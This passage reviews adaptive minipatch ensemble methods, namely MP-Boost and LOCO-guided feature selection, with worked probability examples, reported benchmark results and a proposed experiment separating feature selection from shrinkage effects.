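Ridge regression is a poor target when most features are irrelevant. LeJeune and colleagues point out that the best linear predictor in this case uses only the relevant features, so an ideal ensemble would give all its weight to members trained on exactly those features.

Uniform sampling rarely selects all or nearly all of the relevant features. Suppose ten of 500 features matter and each fit keeps every feature with probability 0.12. An average fit has 1.2 of the relevant features, and 28% of fits have none. Only about one fit in 1.6 billion has all ten. Two features that matter only in combination appear together in 1.4% of fits. Most of the computation therefore goes into fits that reveal little about the features that matter.

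### Adaptive minipatches in MP-Boost

*MP-Boost* (Toghani and Allen, 2020) describes an early attempt to direct the draws, a classifier that starts with uniform probabilities and trains one decision tree at a time, each on a new minipatch. Each tree votes +1 or −1, and the classifier adds the votes for each training point. It then updates the row and column probabilities separately.

With the logistic option, a row's selection probability is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(yF)), where y is its label (+1 or −1) and F is its total vote. A row with a total of 3 votes in the wrong direction has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.047 for one with 3 votes in the right direction, so it is about 20 times as likely to enter the next minipatch.

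Mislabelled points can therefore keep gaining influence, which is the opposite of what Grandvalet found for bagging. Toghani and Allen also offer a version that considers only whether the total vote is right or wrong, which limits the ratio to 2.7.

For columns, the method redistributes probability among the features in the current minipatch according to their importance in the new tree. Suppose the minipatch contains two features, each with a probability of 0.25, and 80% of the new tree's improvement comes from one of them. The default setting gives equal weight to the old probabilities and the new scores, so that feature's probability rises to 0.325 and the other's falls to 0.175.

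Toghani and Allen compared adaptive with uniform draws on one task, telling handwritten 3s from 8s. Each minipatch had 500 of about 12,000 images and 30 of 784 pixels. They made the image draws uniform, then the pixel draws, then both, and repeated each run five times. Test accuracy was highest when both were adaptive, although they show this only as curves. They also compared the full method with other tree ensembles on 13 tasks. The table gives test accuracy and training time for four of these tasks.

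| Task | MP-Boost | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cones, 10 useful features of 500 | 100%, 2.8 s | 100%, 14 s | 100%, 144 s |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 99.3%, 5.3 s | 99.0%, 6.2 s | 99.0%, 99.5 s |
| Photographs of trucks and cars | 73.7%, 21 s | 74.2%, 53 s | 78.5%, 2,225 s |
| Volkert benchmark | 74.1%, 33 s | 79.0%, 74 s | 77.7%, 553 s |

MP-Boost's main benefit was speed. When every method had only as much time as MP-Boost needed, MP-Boost was the most accurate or tied for first on 11 of the 13 tasks. Without a time limit, it tied for first on three and never won outright.

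Toghani and Allen write that minipatch sampling can make predictions less sensitive to single instances or features. The evidence they cite comes from dropout and least-squares ensembles with uniform draws. They did not retrain after deleting points or features, so their experiments do not show whether adaptive minipatches reduce this sensitivity.

### LOCO-guided minipatches

A newer method samples rows uniformly and adapts only how it samples columns. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, use it to find relevant features with any regression method. LOCO stands for "leave one covariate out", and a feature's LOCO score is the increase in prediction error when the model excludes that feature.

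All features start with the same small probability of being sampled. After training a round of minipatches, the method predicts each training point with the members that did not train on it, then repeats the prediction using only the members that also lack feature j. The score of feature j is the resulting increase in squared error, averaged over the points, and computing it requires no refitting. Features with higher scores get higher probabilities in the next round, up to a cap of 0.8, while the expected number of features per fit stays the same. After the last round, the method selects every feature with a probability above 0.4.

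With 500 features and an average of 60 per fit, ten relevant features at the cap would take 8 of the 60 places on average. If the other 490 shared the remaining 52 equally, each would be selected with probability 0.106, barely below the initial 0.12. An average fit would contain eight of the ten relevant features instead of 1.2, and about one fit in nine would contain all ten.

Liu and Zheng prove that the method finds exactly the relevant features under several conditions, including independent features and well-trained members. Another condition is that the selection probabilities stay close to a sequence that does not depend on the training data. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the data have only a limited effect on the draws.

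Their main simulations had 200 points and 500 features, ten of them relevant. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant features and selects few others. In linear models whose relevant features were correlated with each other, the adaptive method scored higher than the lasso, the elastic net and two forms of stability selection. When relevant features were also correlated with irrelevant ones, every method did worse, but the adaptive method remained among the best.

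These scores do not isolate the benefit of adaptive draws, because the competing methods did not use uniform minipatches. The closest comparison is a single simulation that tracks the method from its uniform first round to its third. The scores of relevant and irrelevant features became easier to tell apart, and the probabilities separated even more clearly. This is reasonable evidence that adaptation helps identify features, but it does not measure how much F1 improves.

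Liu and Zheng also analysed two sets of gene-expression data. In the first, with 71 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes, their method selected three genes that earlier studies had often reported. Two of them had a correlation of 0.978, which makes it hard for many methods to select both. The cross-validated lasso found the same three genes but also selected 38 others. Nobody knows the full set of relevant genes, so a shorter list is not necessarily more accurate.

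The second data set had 507 people and 200 genes, and the task was to predict a cognition score. Random forests trained on the genes chosen by the adaptive method had lower average error than those trained on genes from three other methods, for every list length from 1 to 20. Across ten training sets, each leaving out a different tenth of the people, the method selected nine genes in total and chose four of them every time. This is some evidence about the stability of the selection, but little evidence about adaptive draws, because there was no uniform version for comparison.

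A LOCO score does not measure feature instability either, because it depends on the change in error rather than the change in prediction. If the true value is 3 and removing a feature moves the prediction from 2 to 4, the squared error stays at 1. The score also uses probabilities learned while the feature was present. Measuring feature instability would require rerunning every round without the feature. Liu and Zheng did not do this, nor did they measure instance instability.

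### Separating better selection from weaker shrinkage

Adaptive draws can improve predictions simply because they shrink useful features less, even if they choose features no better than a well-tuned uniform ensemble would. With independent features and ideal members, Liu and Zheng's formulas imply that the ensemble keeps a share of each feature's effect roughly equal to the probability of drawing that feature. At a probability of 0.12, losing the rest of the effect raises the squared error by 77% of the variance that the feature contributes to the response, compared with only 4% at a probability of 0.8. Multiplying all of a uniform ensemble's predictions by a suitable factor could recover some of this difference.

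A fair test would compare three ensembles with the same base learner, number of fits, rows per fit and average number of features per fit. One would draw features uniformly, one would adapt its probabilities to the training data, and one would use fixed, unequal probabilities learned from separate data. Each would multiply its predictions by a factor tuned on held-out data. If the adaptive ensemble still predicted better than the uniform one, weaker overall shrinkage could not fully explain the improvement.

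One would then need to retrain the same ensembles after deleting single rows and columns, with the adaptive one relearning its probabilities each time. If the ensemble with fixed probabilities were less stable than the uniform one, the likely cause would be that it draws a few features so often. If only the adaptive ensemble were less stable, the cause would be the changes in how it draws features.

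This experiment is feasible at the scale of Liu and Zheng's linear simulations. Their rule for the number of minipatches gives about 5,800 least-squares fits per round, or 29,000 over five rounds. Repeating all five rounds once for each of the 200 rows and each of the 500 columns would take about 20 million fits, each with only 80 rows and around 60 columns.
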